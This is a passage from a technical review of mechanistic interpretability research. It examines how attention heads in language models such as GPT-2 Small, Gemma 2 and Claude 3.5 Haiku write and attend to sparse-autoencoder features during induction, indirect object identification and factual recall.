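The residual-stream feature is equally active in every row. The attention-layer feature is active only when heads in layer 14 wrote the information, and splitting it by head separates the three middle rows. The attention-layer feature is inactive both when information was carried forward and when the MLP layer wrote it, so it can't distinguish those two cases.

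Residual-stream features are probably often carried forward from earlier layers. If a head in layer 11 writes a basketball feature, that feature could stay active in every later layer, and a researcher who looked only at layer 14 might search for the responsible head in the wrong layer.

Opposed contributions also occur in real models. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, trained SAEs on the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small and used transcoders for its MLP layers. They tested a layer 1 feature that is active inside square brackets on the string "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4". At "3", after the inner bracket has closed, a feature for opening brackets supplied 314 per cent of the final activation, while a feature for closing brackets reduced it. Both effects went mainly through the same head. Splitting the activation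 by head would show only that head's net effect, so we need to split it by source token to see that the head adds to the activation for opening brackets and subtracts from it for closing brackets.

Knowing which head produces a feature can also change how we interpret it. In the two-layer model GELU-2L, Kissane and colleagues studied a feature that promotes the word "board". It is active when a token appears for the second time and "board" followed it the first time. The feature is inactive after "the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", even though the model confidently predicts "board" there. It became active when they changed the sentence so that "chalkboard" had already appeared. One induction head explained 94 per cent of the variation in the feature's activation.

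The feature therefore represents one route to "board", namely repetition. A residual-stream SAE might merge all the routes into a single feature for "the next word is board", because they push the stream in similar directions. The study doesn't compare the two kinds of SAE on this point. On the Jordan prompt, the corresponding distinction would be between "basketball" as a fact about Jordan, which subject heads write in Pythia-2.8B, and "basketball" as one of many sports, which relation heads write.

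Induction features that are each specific to one next word made up about 5 per cent of the live features in the GELU-2L SAE. Kissane and colleagues point out that if a larger model has many feature families with one feature per word, its SAEs may need extremely large dictionaries.

### Most heads in GPT-2 Small seem to have several roles

For each of the model's 144 heads, Kissane and colleagues listed the ten features with the highest head attribution and judged whether they were related. All ten were related for only 14 heads. Another eight heads had one or two exceptions, and four had features in two clear groups. The remaining 118 were more mixed. The paper estimates that about 90 per cent of heads are polysemantic, which includes every head outside the first 14. If we treat the eight heads with one or two exceptions as having a single role, the figure is 85 per cent.

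The researchers checked one case without SAEs. The top features of head 10.2 (head 2 in layer 10) suggested that it does two unrelated tasks. One is copying a digit from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8" followed later by "Image 5/8". The other is predicting the random-looking characters at the end of a shortened web address. The researchers wrote a set of prompts for each task and ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time. On both tasks, ablating 10.2 raised the model's loss more than ablating any other head.

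This confirms that head 10.2 has at least two roles, but for the other 129 heads, the evidence is the list of features and the annotator's judgement of what counts as one role. All ten features of head 5.10, for example, respond to the topic of a text and promote words related to it. The annotator labelled the head polysemantic because some of the topics are unrelated, but Kissane and colleagues say one could also call it a general context head.

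Listing only ten features per head introduces an error in the other direction. A typical layer has 24,576 features and 12 heads, or about 2,000 features per head, so the ten with the highest attribution may all reflect the head's most prominent role. Some of the 14 candidates could have other roles that appear only in lower-ranked features. The ranking also favours features that come mostly from one head, so it reveals little about what a head does jointly with others.

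Despite these problems, the lists help show what individual heads do. They recovered roles that earlier studies had found by other methods, including induction and detecting repeated tokens, and suggested new ones, such as copying prepositions. Attention weights alone would not have shown that head 10.2 writes both digits and pieces of web addresses.

### Two induction heads that only look redundant

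Language models often have many induction heads, and it is unclear why they need more than one. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. The top features of 5.1 were mostly active in long-prefix induction, where at least two tokens in a row have appeared before. For example, in "A B C … A B", both A and B match, and the head predicts C. Short-prefix induction needs only B to match.

The features suggested that head 5.1 specialises in long prefixes, so the team tested heads 5.1 and 5.5 on random repeated tokens. They measured each head's induction score, which is its average attention to the token that induction would predict. The score for 5.1 rose from below 0.3 with a one-token prefix to above 0.7 with longer ones. The score for 5.5 was already about 0.7 with a one-token prefix.

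They then took real examples of long-prefix induction from ordinary text and replaced the earlier of the two matching tokens with a random one, so that only one still matched. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. Consistent with this, head 5.1's direct contribution to the correct next word rose sharply with longer prefixes, while head 5.5's stayed roughly constant.

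This is the best supported of the three findings, because several tests without SAEs also support it. It also shows how a head-level description can mislead. On a long-prefix example, both heads attend to the same token and promote the same word, so they look like duplicates. On a short-prefix example, only head 5.5 has much effect. The heads' effects could add up when both are active, or one head could compensate for the other. Telling these possibilities apart would require ablating the heads separately and together, which these tests did not include.

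A prompt that Ge and colleagues studied fits this division of labour. The model has to predict the final "M" in "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM". The feature that promotes "M" gets most of its activation through head 5.1, and the two tokens before it, "in" and "Web", also appear together earlier in the text. But other models may divide the work differently. Kissane and colleagues note that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, found long-prefix induction in both of the heads they examined in a two-layer model.

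The induction score counts only exact repeats. HeadVis, a tool on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread for inspecting attention heads, also shows "fuzzy" induction, in which a head matches features instead of identical tokens. Two heads with similar induction scores could still differ in how they handle fuzzy matches.

### The word "and" in a sentence with two names

The third finding comes from indirect object identification. Given a sentence such as "When John and Mary met for lunch, John handed a menu to", the model has to answer "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2023) identifies the heads of GPT-2 Small that do this. Some heads detect at the second "John" that the name is a repeat. Others carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". Part of the signal concerns where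 "John" first appeared, but Wang and colleagues could not tell how the model represents that position.

Kissane and colleagues decomposed the output of attention layer 5 at the second "John" into features and removed them one at a time. Hundreds of features were active there on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the lead of "Mary" over "John" by more than 0.2 logits on average when removed. Two of them are active on repeated names that first came before "and", as in "John and Mary". The third is active on repeated names that first came after it, as in "Mary and John". So these features seemed to mark whether the name first came before or after "and", not its distance from the start of the text or from the second mention.

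To test this without SAEs, they replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from other prompts. In one experiment, the other prompts had different names and extra text before the first mention and between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93 per cent of its preference for the right name, on a scale where zeroing the two outputs counts as 0. In a second experiment, they changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model kept 43 per cent, although far less of the text was different.

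The result supports the idea that the model uses "and", but not the paper's stronger hypothesis that only the side of "and" matters. Other replacements kept between 29 per cent ("including") and 68 per cent ("plus"). If the signal depended entirely on the word "and", we would expect all the replacements to do about equally badly. "Plus" may do better because it joins two names in a similar way. A related feature in layer 3 responds to "or" as well as "and", so the model may represent a broader kind of link between names.

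This distinction would not be visible from the heads alone. All three layer 5 features come mainly from head 5.5, according to head attribution, and that head's attention pattern looks like ordinary induction whichever name comes first. Ge and colleagues independently found "and"-related features with their own SAEs. They traced one example with the names in each order and found that the two circuits used the same attention heads but completely different features. They call their interpretation non-rigorous and did not test it by intervention, so the causal evidence comes from Kissane and colleagues.

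SAEs can also help to find the heads for a task in the first place. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, trained a small SAE on the outputs of GPT-2 Small's heads for only ten prompts. Half were positive examples, which the model can complete correctly, and half were similar negative examples with no right answer. For each head and prompt, they kept only the number of the most active feature, which they call a code. If $P_h$ and $N_h$ are the sets of codes that head $h$ uses on positive and negative examples, its score is

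$$u_h = \frac{|P_h \setminus N_h|}{|P_h \cup N_h|}$$

A head with codes 3, 7 and 9 on positive examples and only 7 on negative ones would score 2/3. Heads with high scores go into the circuit. The procedure usually takes less than 15 seconds, and it matched or outperformed three established methods in nearly all comparisons on three tasks with known circuits.

On the task with two names, their circuit has 40 heads. When they replaced the outputs of all other heads with outputs from corrupted prompts, the correct name's logit was 3.62 higher than the other name's, compared with 3.55 in the intact model and 4.11 with Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit. They chose the cut-off score for their circuit by how well the circuit matched the known one, which a researcher couldn't do for a task with no known circuit. They also did not interpret the codes, so the method finds heads without explaining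 what those heads write.

### What carries over to factual recall

None of these tasks is factual recall. In induction and the two-name task, the model has to copy an answer that is already in the prompt. The Jordan prompt doesn't contain "basketball", so the model has to recall it. In Pythia-2.8B, MLP layers look up the sport at the token positions of the athlete's name, and an attention-output SAE doesn't cover that step.

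The findings suggest what to look for once heads start to move the answer. The same extraction heads may write different features on different prompts. Whether a head that extracts sports for athletes and languages for countries looks polysemantic depends on how broadly we define a role, but its active features would show which of the two it is writing. Heads that seem to duplicate each other may also work under different conditions. L16H20 and L21H9 both write an athlete's sport, and a researcher could check whether one of them responds mainly to famous athletes, or to athletes who can be identified by first name alone.

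The quality of the SAEs is a greater worry. On the task with two names, Kissane and colleagues' reconstructions were good enough in the induction layers, but not in the later layers that contain the name movers and the heads that send signals to them. Of the heads in this task, name movers are the most similar to extraction heads, since they attend from the last position to a name and write the answer. The most detailed result from these SAEs therefore concerns an earlier step, and we can't assume the method would work as well for extraction.

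Another problem with O'Neill and Bui's method is that it averages each head's output over all positions in the prompt, which would mix what L16H20 writes at the name with what it writes at "of".

### Finding the heads with residual-stream SAEs

Much of this advantage disappears if a researcher has residual-stream SAEs at every layer, because comparing two neighbouring layers also shows what was added between them. Kamath and colleagues use this in their head loadings. Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at "of" before a block and $x_i'$ the stream after it. For a target feature $t$ with activation $f_t$ and decoder direction $d_t$,

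$$f_t\, d_t \cdot x_i' = f_t\, d_t \cdot x_i + f_t\, d_t \cdot a_i + f_t\, d_t \cdot m_i$$

The three terms on the right are what the stream carried forward, what the attention layer added and what the MLP layer added. The attention output is a sum over heads and source positions, and the residual stream at each source position is a sum of features, a constant and an error term:

$$a_i = \sum_h \sum_j A_{ij}^h\, W_O^h W_V^h \Big(\sum_s f_s\, d_s + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon_j\Big)$$

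(If the layer normalises its input, the vectors in brackets first go through that step with its scale frozen.) Substituting this into the attention term gives one term for each pair of head and source feature, which is the head loading defined earlier for edges in an attribution graph.

With this split, we can distinguish all five rows of the basketball table. Information carried forward appears in the first term, the MLP layer's contribution appears in the third, and each head has its own loading. An attention-output SAE alone can't separate information carried forward from the MLP layer's contribution.

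Residual-stream features can also show which heads might use a piece of information later, whereas head loadings and DFA identify the heads that write a feature. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) takes a feature's decoder direction and passes it through the query and key weights of every head in the next layer. This requires no prompt and suits the question because heads take their input from the residual stream.

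An example from Kamath and colleagues shows how much the heads can add to residual-stream features. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to whether the color of a banana is yellow, and then to whether it is red. A feature for plausible properties was active only for yellow, and one for discordant statements only for red. Both received input from features at "banana", but many of these were generic noun features that did not explain the different answers. The heads did differ, with one group carrying the information for yellow and another for red. The same two groups seemed to check whether a sum was correct.

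The researchers then changed the answer from "Yes" to "No" by weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the input that these heads use for their queries. Scaling the output of a single head could also flip the answer, and scaling several heads made the effect stronger. The task is to check a stated fact rather than recall one, but it depends on knowledge that is not in the prompt.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains the model further to make its attention sparse, so the heads are easier to trace. When a prompt asked for the opposite of "large", five late-layer attention connections carried 80 per cent of the attribution from features for "large" to the answer "small". These connections worked in parallel, as additive heads would. Because the extra training changes the model, the original may use more heads for the same task.

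### Which kind of SAE loses less

Kamath and colleagues tried combining attention-output SAEs with transcoders, which would also give each head its own contribution. They chose residual-stream SAEs instead because errors accumulate when separate parts have to add up to the whole stream. In an 18-layer model, the stream after the last layer would contain the errors of 18 attention SAEs and 18 transcoders. If each error had length 1, the total would have length 6 with all the errors at right angles to each other, or 36 with all of them pointing the same way. A residual-stream SAE reconstructs the whole stream directly at each layer, which leaves only one error term there.

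The single error from reconstructing the residual stream directly could still be larger than the accumulated errors from reconstructing its parts. However, Kamath and colleagues found that reconstructing the stream from its parts gave larger errors overall, and that error terms then dominated the attributions.

Residual-stream SAEs may miss a small update that an attention-output SAE would capture. Suppose an attention layer's update is a tenth as long as the residual-stream vector and at right angles to the rest of it, so that it accounts for about 1 per cent of the squared length. A residual-stream SAE that leaves 10 per cent of the squared length unexplained could miss the whole update without this being apparent from its overall score. The attention-output SAE has only that update to reconstruct.

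Head loadings are also a less direct measure than DFA of what activates a feature. DFA uses the encoder and splits the sum that determines whether the feature is active. Head loadings measure how far a head writes along the feature's decoder direction. If the decoder directions for "basketball" and "volleyball" overlap, a head that writes "volleyball" will also get a positive loading on an active basketball feature.

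The main drawback that Kamath and colleagues mention concerns MLP layers. With residual-stream SAEs, they estimate the effect of one feature on another through an MLP layer from a gradient, which depends on the prompt. For example, if a neuron outputs $\max(0, u - 3)$, a small increase in $u$ raises the output by the same amount when $u$ is 4, but has no effect when $u$ is 2. An edge that is strong on one prompt can therefore vanish on another. Ge and colleagues' transcoders avoid this problem because the weight between an earlier feature and an active transcoder feature is the same for every input once attention and normalisation are fixed. However, transcoders introduce their own approximation error.

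For the Jordan prompt, this limitation mainly affects the lookup at the name, where MLP layers turn "Michael Jordan" into "basketball". A gradient measured there might not hold for another athlete, or even for Jordan in a different sentence. The later transfer from "Jordan" to "of" goes through attention, and head loadings divide that transfer exactly among the heads for this prompt, except for the SAE's error term.

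## Why the heads attend to the subject

Direct feature attribution and head loadings treat the attention weights as fixed, so on the Jordan prompt they can't show why a head attends to "Jordan" rather than to "plays" or the start of the text. The reason matters for understanding how heads cooperate, since heads that attend to the name because of the same feature will all contribute less when that feature is absent, even if each writes something different.

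### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of two residual-stream vectors and one fixed matrix:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\; x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

Here $i$ is the current position ("of") and $j$ is an earlier one ("Jordan"). A residual-stream SAE writes each vector as a sum of features, a constant and an error term. Kamath and colleagues substitute that sum on both sides and multiply out, which they call QK attribution:

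$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\Big(\sum_s \sum_t f_s(x_i)\, f_t(x_j)\; d_s^\top W_{QK}\, d_t \;+\; \text{terms with } b_{\text{dec}} \text{ or } \varepsilon\Big)$$

The terms of the double sum add up exactly to the score when, as before, we freeze the scale of any normalisation. Each term belongs to a pair of features, one at the query position and one at the key position, so we can arrange the terms in a table.

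Here is an invented example for one head, with two active features at each position. The numbers in brackets are activations.

| At "of" | Athlete (3) at "Jordan" | End of a name (2) at "Jordan" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport requested (2) | 3.0 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| Preposition (1) | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2.7 | 0.8 | 3.5 |

The entry of 3.0 is 2 × 3 × 0.5, where 0.5 is the value of $d_s^\top W_{QK} d_t/\sqrt{d_h}$ for this pair. The softmax exponentiates scores, so this one entry multiplies the head's attention to "Jordan" relative to any other position by $e^3$, about 20.

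Each entry depends on two features at once, so the score can't be divided uniquely among single features. Removing the athlete feature lowers the score by 2.7, and removing the sport feature lowers it by 3.4. Removing both lowers it by only 3.1 rather than 6.1, because the entry of 3.0 depends on both features and adding the two separate drops counts it twice.

Real tables are much larger. With 50 active features at each position, a table has 2,500 entries, and Kamath and colleagues sort them by size and read the labels of the largest. Large entries can also involve the error term, and those have no label.

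### What the table leaves out

The table explains one position's score, but the attention that position receives also depends on the scores of the other positions. Suppose "Jordan" and the first token of the text are the only positions in the example that receive significant attention. If the first token scores 1.5, the head puts 88 per cent of its attention on "Jordan". If it scores 5.5, the share falls to 12 per cent, even though the table's entries for "Jordan" have not changed.

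For the same reason, a large entry can be irrelevant. The SAE adds the same constant $b_{\text{dec}}$ at every position, so a query feature paired with this constant on the key side adds about the same amount to every score, and the softmax cancels it. We could avoid both problems by subtracting the table for one position from the table for another, which leaves only the pairs that make the head attend more to one than the other. Kamath and colleagues compute attributions, including negative ones, for all positions, but they have to look for the inhibitory effects that matter by hand.

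Position in the text is a further complication, because GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding. Position is therefore part of the residual stream and can appear as a feature. *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, a write-up of a two-week project, describes such features in SAEs trained directly on the query and key vectors of single heads. In a two-layer model, nearly every feature of a head that attends to the previous token corresponded to one position, and the query feature for position 40 matched the key feature for position 39. In GPT-2 Small, each positional feature covered 10 to 20 positions.

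Pythia and Gemma models use rotary encoding instead. It rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on position, so the score depends on the distance between them:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\; x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i}\, W_K\, x_j$$

where $R_{j-i}$ is the rotation for that distance. A pair of features then has no single weight. Suppose a pair adds 2 to the score at distance zero and the rotation is 0.1 radians per token. At a distance of 5 tokens, the pair adds $2\cos(0.5)$, or about 1.8, and at 20 tokens it subtracts 0.8. Kamath and colleagues derive their method for attention without this rotation and say that it extends to the common variants. On a factual prompt, a researcher would have to calculate the table for the actual distance between the name and the last word, and could not assume that it holds for a longer sentence.

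### Names, opposites and multiple choice

Kamath and colleagues applied QK attribution to a prompt in which Claude 3.5 Haiku repeats the name "Sally" after "Aunt". An earlier attribution graph had shown only that information went from "Sally" to the end of the prompt. The QK attributions suggest that this happens because the heads attend to names in general and, more specifically, to the names of aunts and uncles.

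To test this, the researchers took the heads with the highest loadings between the two tokens and removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the input those heads used to compute their keys. The heads' values stayed the same, so any effect had to come from a change in where they attended. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other typical names for aunts. In this experiment, other heads seemed to compensate once the first ones stopped attending to the name. A QK table accounts for one head's attention on the original run, so it would not show which other heads would attend to "Sally" if that head stopped.

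Several pairs of features can also contribute separately to a head's attention to the same token. When the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". Part of the attention score comes from "Mary" features at the end of the text and "token after Mary" features at "Sue". Another part comes from aunt-or-uncle features at both positions. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with aunt-or-uncle, are weak. The head may therefore keep attending to "Sue" even if one of the two main pairs is removed, which is a kind of redundancy within a single head.

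On the French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit", the heads that turn "small" into "large" attend to "petit" partly because of "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. Weakening the "opposite" features made the model predict synonyms such as "faible". The relation in this prompt is the request for an opposite and the subject is "petit", so the relation helps determine whether the heads attend to the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found little such dependence in the subject heads of Pythia-2.8B, which extract an athlete's sport even when the prompt asks for his country.

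The multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War is closer to factual recall. The heads that carry the letter "B" to the answer attend to the tokens of the option "1945", where "correct answer" features are active. Part of the attention score comes from pairing these features with a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. Another part comes from pairing them with the constant on the query side, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers whatever the context. When the researchers weakened the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to another option, the model's choice changed accordingly.

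This explains how the model finds the option it has marked as correct, but not how it determines that 1945 is the right year. The "correct answer" features seemed to come from features for 1945 and for the end of the war. Error terms hid the information from other tokens, and the researchers could not trace it further.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied one of the heads involved over a large sample of text and found that it had a broader role. The text on which it was most active contained no multiple-choice questions. In the examples they examined, the head matched a feature for content that the model had marked as relevant with a feature for being about to use that content. It did this when the model was classifying the sentiment of a text, for example, and in a dialogue between two speakers. The different "relevant" features were nearly at right angles to each other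 in the residual stream, but the head's key weights mapped them to similar directions. Their best guess is that the head has a single role, though they checked only a handful of examples.

Factual knowledge can also affect the attention scores. In the question about the color of a banana, the pair of "yellow" and "banana" features adds to the score of the heads that carry the information for yellow and subtracts from the score of those that carry it for red. With "red", the signs reverse. The association between bananas and yellow is therefore at least partly in the QK weights. Most studies of factual recall look for stored facts in MLP layers or in the OV circuits of heads, and would miss an association like this.

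### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues provide the most direct evidence connecting SAE features, facts and several heads. They took roughly 7,500 to 10,900 entities of each of four types (basketball players, films, cities and songs) from Wikidata, a public database. They prompted the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B for attributes such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they left out the rest. They later repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

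For each residual-stream SAE feature, they compared how often it was active at the last token of known and unknown names:

$$s_k = P(f_k > 0 \mid \text{known}) - P(f_k > 0 \mid \text{unknown})$$

A feature that is active on 90 per cent of the known players and 10 per cent of the unknown ones scores 0.8 for players. The researchers ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types of entity, to find features that work for all of them. They ranked features for unknown names in the same way, with the sign reversed. The best features were in the middle layers. As a further check, they tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" features were active more often on these titles, and the "known" features less often.

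The extraction heads L18H5 and L20H3 in Gemma 2 2B were identified by running a prompt about an unknown entity and inserting head outputs from a prompt about a known one, to see which heads mattered. Both write facts about the entity, but not always the same ones. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the words L18H5 promotes most include two of his teams, the Clippers and the Raptors, while those for L20H3 include "NBA", "basketball" and "Clippers". For the German town of Detmold, L18H5 promotes "Westfalen", the region, and L20H3 also promotes "Germany".

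To test how the features affect attention to the name, the researchers changed the residual stream at its last token:

$$x_j \leftarrow x_j + \alpha\, d_k$$

Here $d_k$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the Gemma models, they used a strength of 100, roughly a fifth of what they needed to make the chat model refuse questions. They added the "unknown" feature to known names and the "known" feature to unknown ones, and measured the change in attention to the name, averaged over all heads in later layers. Using 100 prompts, they compared each feature with ten random SAE features from the same layer, added at the same strength. The table counts the comparisons in which the difference was statistically significant and in the expected direction.

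| Model | "Known" feature raises attention | "Unknown" feature lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The exception is the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 9B. The second-best "unknown" feature in that model did lower attention in 9 of 10 comparisons, so the top-ranked feature may have been a poor choice. All ten comparisons in each cell use the same known or unknown feature, so they show that this one feature's effect differs from that of arbitrary features, not that ten separate features have such an effect. They also don't measure how large the effect is.

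In Gemma 2 2B, the features affect L18H5 and L20H3 together, so these heads can each add a separate fact and still depend on the same condition. Suppose each head adds 1 logit to "basketball" on a prompt about a known player. Removing one head lowers the logit by 1 and removing both lowers it by 2, so their effects add. But if a feature at the name halves both heads' attention, their total contribution falls from 2 logits to 1 without any direct change to either head. Ablating the heads would not show that their contributions rise and fall together.

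Ferrando and colleagues' explanation is that the features change the heads' keys. This is plausible, but their intervention does not isolate the effect on the keys. Adding a feature to the residual stream changes what every later layer receives at that position, including the MLP layers and the heads' values. The narrower intervention from the "Aunt Sally" case would be a better test, because it changes a feature only where selected heads compute their keys. A QK table for L18H5 would also show which features at the last word interact with the "unknown" feature, and whether any of them represent the relation in the prompt.

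### A head that attends to the foreign city

Luger and colleagues found another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku whose attention depends on factual knowledge, and this time they could examine the geometry of its queries and keys. The head attends mostly between places, people and teams. In one sentence, it attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. This suggested that the head attends between things that do not belong together.

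They tested this idea on 185 sentences, each of which lists five cities as being in one country when one of them is not. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four. To find out why, they computed the head's query for each country and its key for each city, and subtracted the average query and the average key. They then measured the cosine similarity between the queries and the keys, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

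| Compared vectors | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Country's query and keys of its own cities | −0.47 |
| Country's query and keys of cities elsewhere | +0.01 |
| Country and its own cities in the residual stream | +0.17 |

In the residual stream, a country is slightly similar to its own cities. The head's query and key weights reverse that similarity.

The near-zero value for foreign cities illustrates competition in the softmax. It suggests that the head attends to the foreign city because the weights push down the scores of the other four, not because the foreign city is a strong match. If the foreign city scores 0 and the others score −2 each, it gets 65 per cent of the attention among the five, compared with 20 per cent if all scored 0. The cause is therefore in the QK tables for the other four cities, and a table for the foreign city alone would explain little.

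In ordinary text, the head was harder to understand. One passage describes a trip to Zambia and mentions Ivory Coast. The head put 87 per cent of its attention from "Ivory" on the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. In QK attribution, the main pair of features was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell to 8 per cent, as expected if the head attends to mismatches. When they substituted each of the 51 other African countries, most produced more attention than Zambia did, but the median was only 27 per cent, so a mismatch with Zambia can't be the whole explanation.

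The Zambian feature at "a" came from an earlier head, which attends from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian non-profit organisation mentioned earlier. The OV circuit of this head writes the Zambian features that the later head reads, which is an example of key composition. From the tokens alone, we would have no reason to connect "a" with Zambia. The same could happen on a factual prompt if an earlier head copied information about an athlete to a later word, as happens in Pythia-6.9B before L26H6 reads the word "sport". We could test the link directly by removing the earlier head and measuring attention to "a" again.

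Luger and colleagues stress that they only partly understand this head. In some examples, the places it connects are all in the same region, with no odd one out. Other examples do not involve places at all.

The researchers also show that QK attributions on single prompts can miss the limits of a rule. The model splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and one early head attends from the second part to the first. The attributions pair a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits that follow, which suggests that the head does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. A QK table for Michael Jordan might likewise be correct for him but lead to a wrong prediction for another athlete.

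### Rules that hold across many prompts

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, combine the QK circuit with the OV circuit to get from single prompts to general descriptions. They trained a separate SAE on each head's output in GPT-2 Small and tried to predict when each output feature would be active. Their basic rule has the form "[Canadian city] … speaks → English". In this example, a query feature at "speaks" makes the head attend to the city, and a feature at the city activates the output feature for "English".

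For each output feature, the researchers selected the 100 key features that increased it most and, for each of these, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores, then ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs. According to the paper, about 100 rules describe most of the features well, although accuracy falls in later layers. The test was fairly easy because it compared the 100 texts on which a feature was most active with 100 on which it was inactive, and left out weak activations, which are harder to predict.

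These rules fail when another token competes for attention. One output feature in the first layer is active at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://". If "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away from "://" and makes the feature less active. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule, because the feature depends partly on "twitter" being absent. To confirm the general effect, they added one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of texts, and the average activation fell further with each copy. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many features have such distractors, ranging from over a quarter to a majority.

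Someone who reads only the texts that most activate a feature would probably miss an absence rule, because those texts rarely contain the distractor. A natural test for the Jordan prompt is to mention a second athlete earlier. If the extraction heads divide their attention between the two names, each will write less of "basketball", even though the features at "Jordan" are the same.

The rules are less suited to extraction heads than to heads in early layers. In the first layer, every input feature corresponds closely to a token, so the rules are easy to read. Extraction heads are in later layers, where MLP layers have changed the residual stream and the rules predict worst. Friedman and colleagues also assume that a head moves the information in the feature that attracts its attention. Ferrando and colleagues' results suggest that this assumption can fail for facts, since a feature for "known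 name" may attract attention while other features at the same token contain the answer.

### Reading directions from the weights

Franco, Rohr and colleagues traced the Dallas prompt with directions taken from the query and key weights instead of SAE features. This relies on singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_{r=1}^{d_h} \sigma_r\,(u_r \cdot x_i)(v_r \cdot x_j)$$

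Each part $r$ depends on one direction $u_r$ at the current position and one direction $v_r$ at the earlier position, and is weighted by the singular value $\sigma_r$. A head in GPT-2 Small has 64 of these parts, compared with the 2,500 pairs in the SAE example. However, the decomposition exists for any matrix, even a random one, so the directions need not correspond to anything the model represents.

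Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, give reasons to expect that a head's singular vectors often align with features. They trained a toy model to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, while one attention head learned to attend whenever a chosen pair of features was present. After training, the head's main singular vectors matched that pair. They also prove that the match is exact if the head depends on a single pair and the features are spread evenly in all directions. When the features were about as unevenly spread as they seem to be in GPT-2, the match in the toy model was still good, with a mean cosine similarity above 0.75.

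The singular vectors on each side are orthogonal, so they can match several features at once only if those features are nearly orthogonal too. In the toy model, some features shared a singular vector when the head had to respond to more pairs than it had dimensions. An extraction head that handles hundreds of facts might be in the same situation.

To test real models, Franco and colleagues used relative attention, which takes competition into account. It subtracts the average score of the other positions:

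$$\tilde{S}_{ij} = S_{ij} - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j' \ne j} S_{ij'}$$

where $m$ is the number of positions. In Pythia-160M, they examined the heads that take part in the task with two names. Typically one to four singular vectors were enough to account for a head's relative attention. When they rotated the singular vectors at random, which preserves the singular values, the contributions were no longer concentrated in a few terms. That makes it unlikely that the result is only a consequence of a few large singular values.

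The count of one to four probably understates how many directions matter. It is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total, so it can leave out terms with the opposite sign. If the terms are +5, +3 and −4, the total is 4 and the first term alone reaches it, although all three affect the score. Franco and colleagues also did not compare the singular vectors with known features in real models, so the evidence that the two match there is indirect.

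There is evidence from earlier work that some singular vectors are nearly identical in several heads. If the extraction heads for athletes shared such a direction on the key side, a single change to the residual stream at "Jordan" could make all of them attend less to the name. One could look for a shared direction in Gemma 2 2B by comparing the key-side singular vectors of L18H5 and L20H3 with the direction of the "unknown" feature.

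## Is a single feature really spread over several heads?

Two heads that attend to "Jordan" because of the same feature could be doing separate jobs, or they could be two parts of one operation that neither performs alone, like the heads that write $b + n$ and $b - n$. According to the attention superposition hypothesis, real models contain many operations split across heads like this. If that is right, studying heads one at a time will often give misleading results.

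*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the elementary operations of an attention layer "attention units". A unit attends between certain tokens, reads something at one of them and writes something at the other. The hypothesis is that a layer has more units than heads and fits them in by spreading them over heads. If so, we should find units that span several heads, and more than one unit in the same head.

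The argument from SAEs has two premises:

1. Each feature in an attention-output SAE corresponds to one attention unit.
2. Many of these features draw on several heads.

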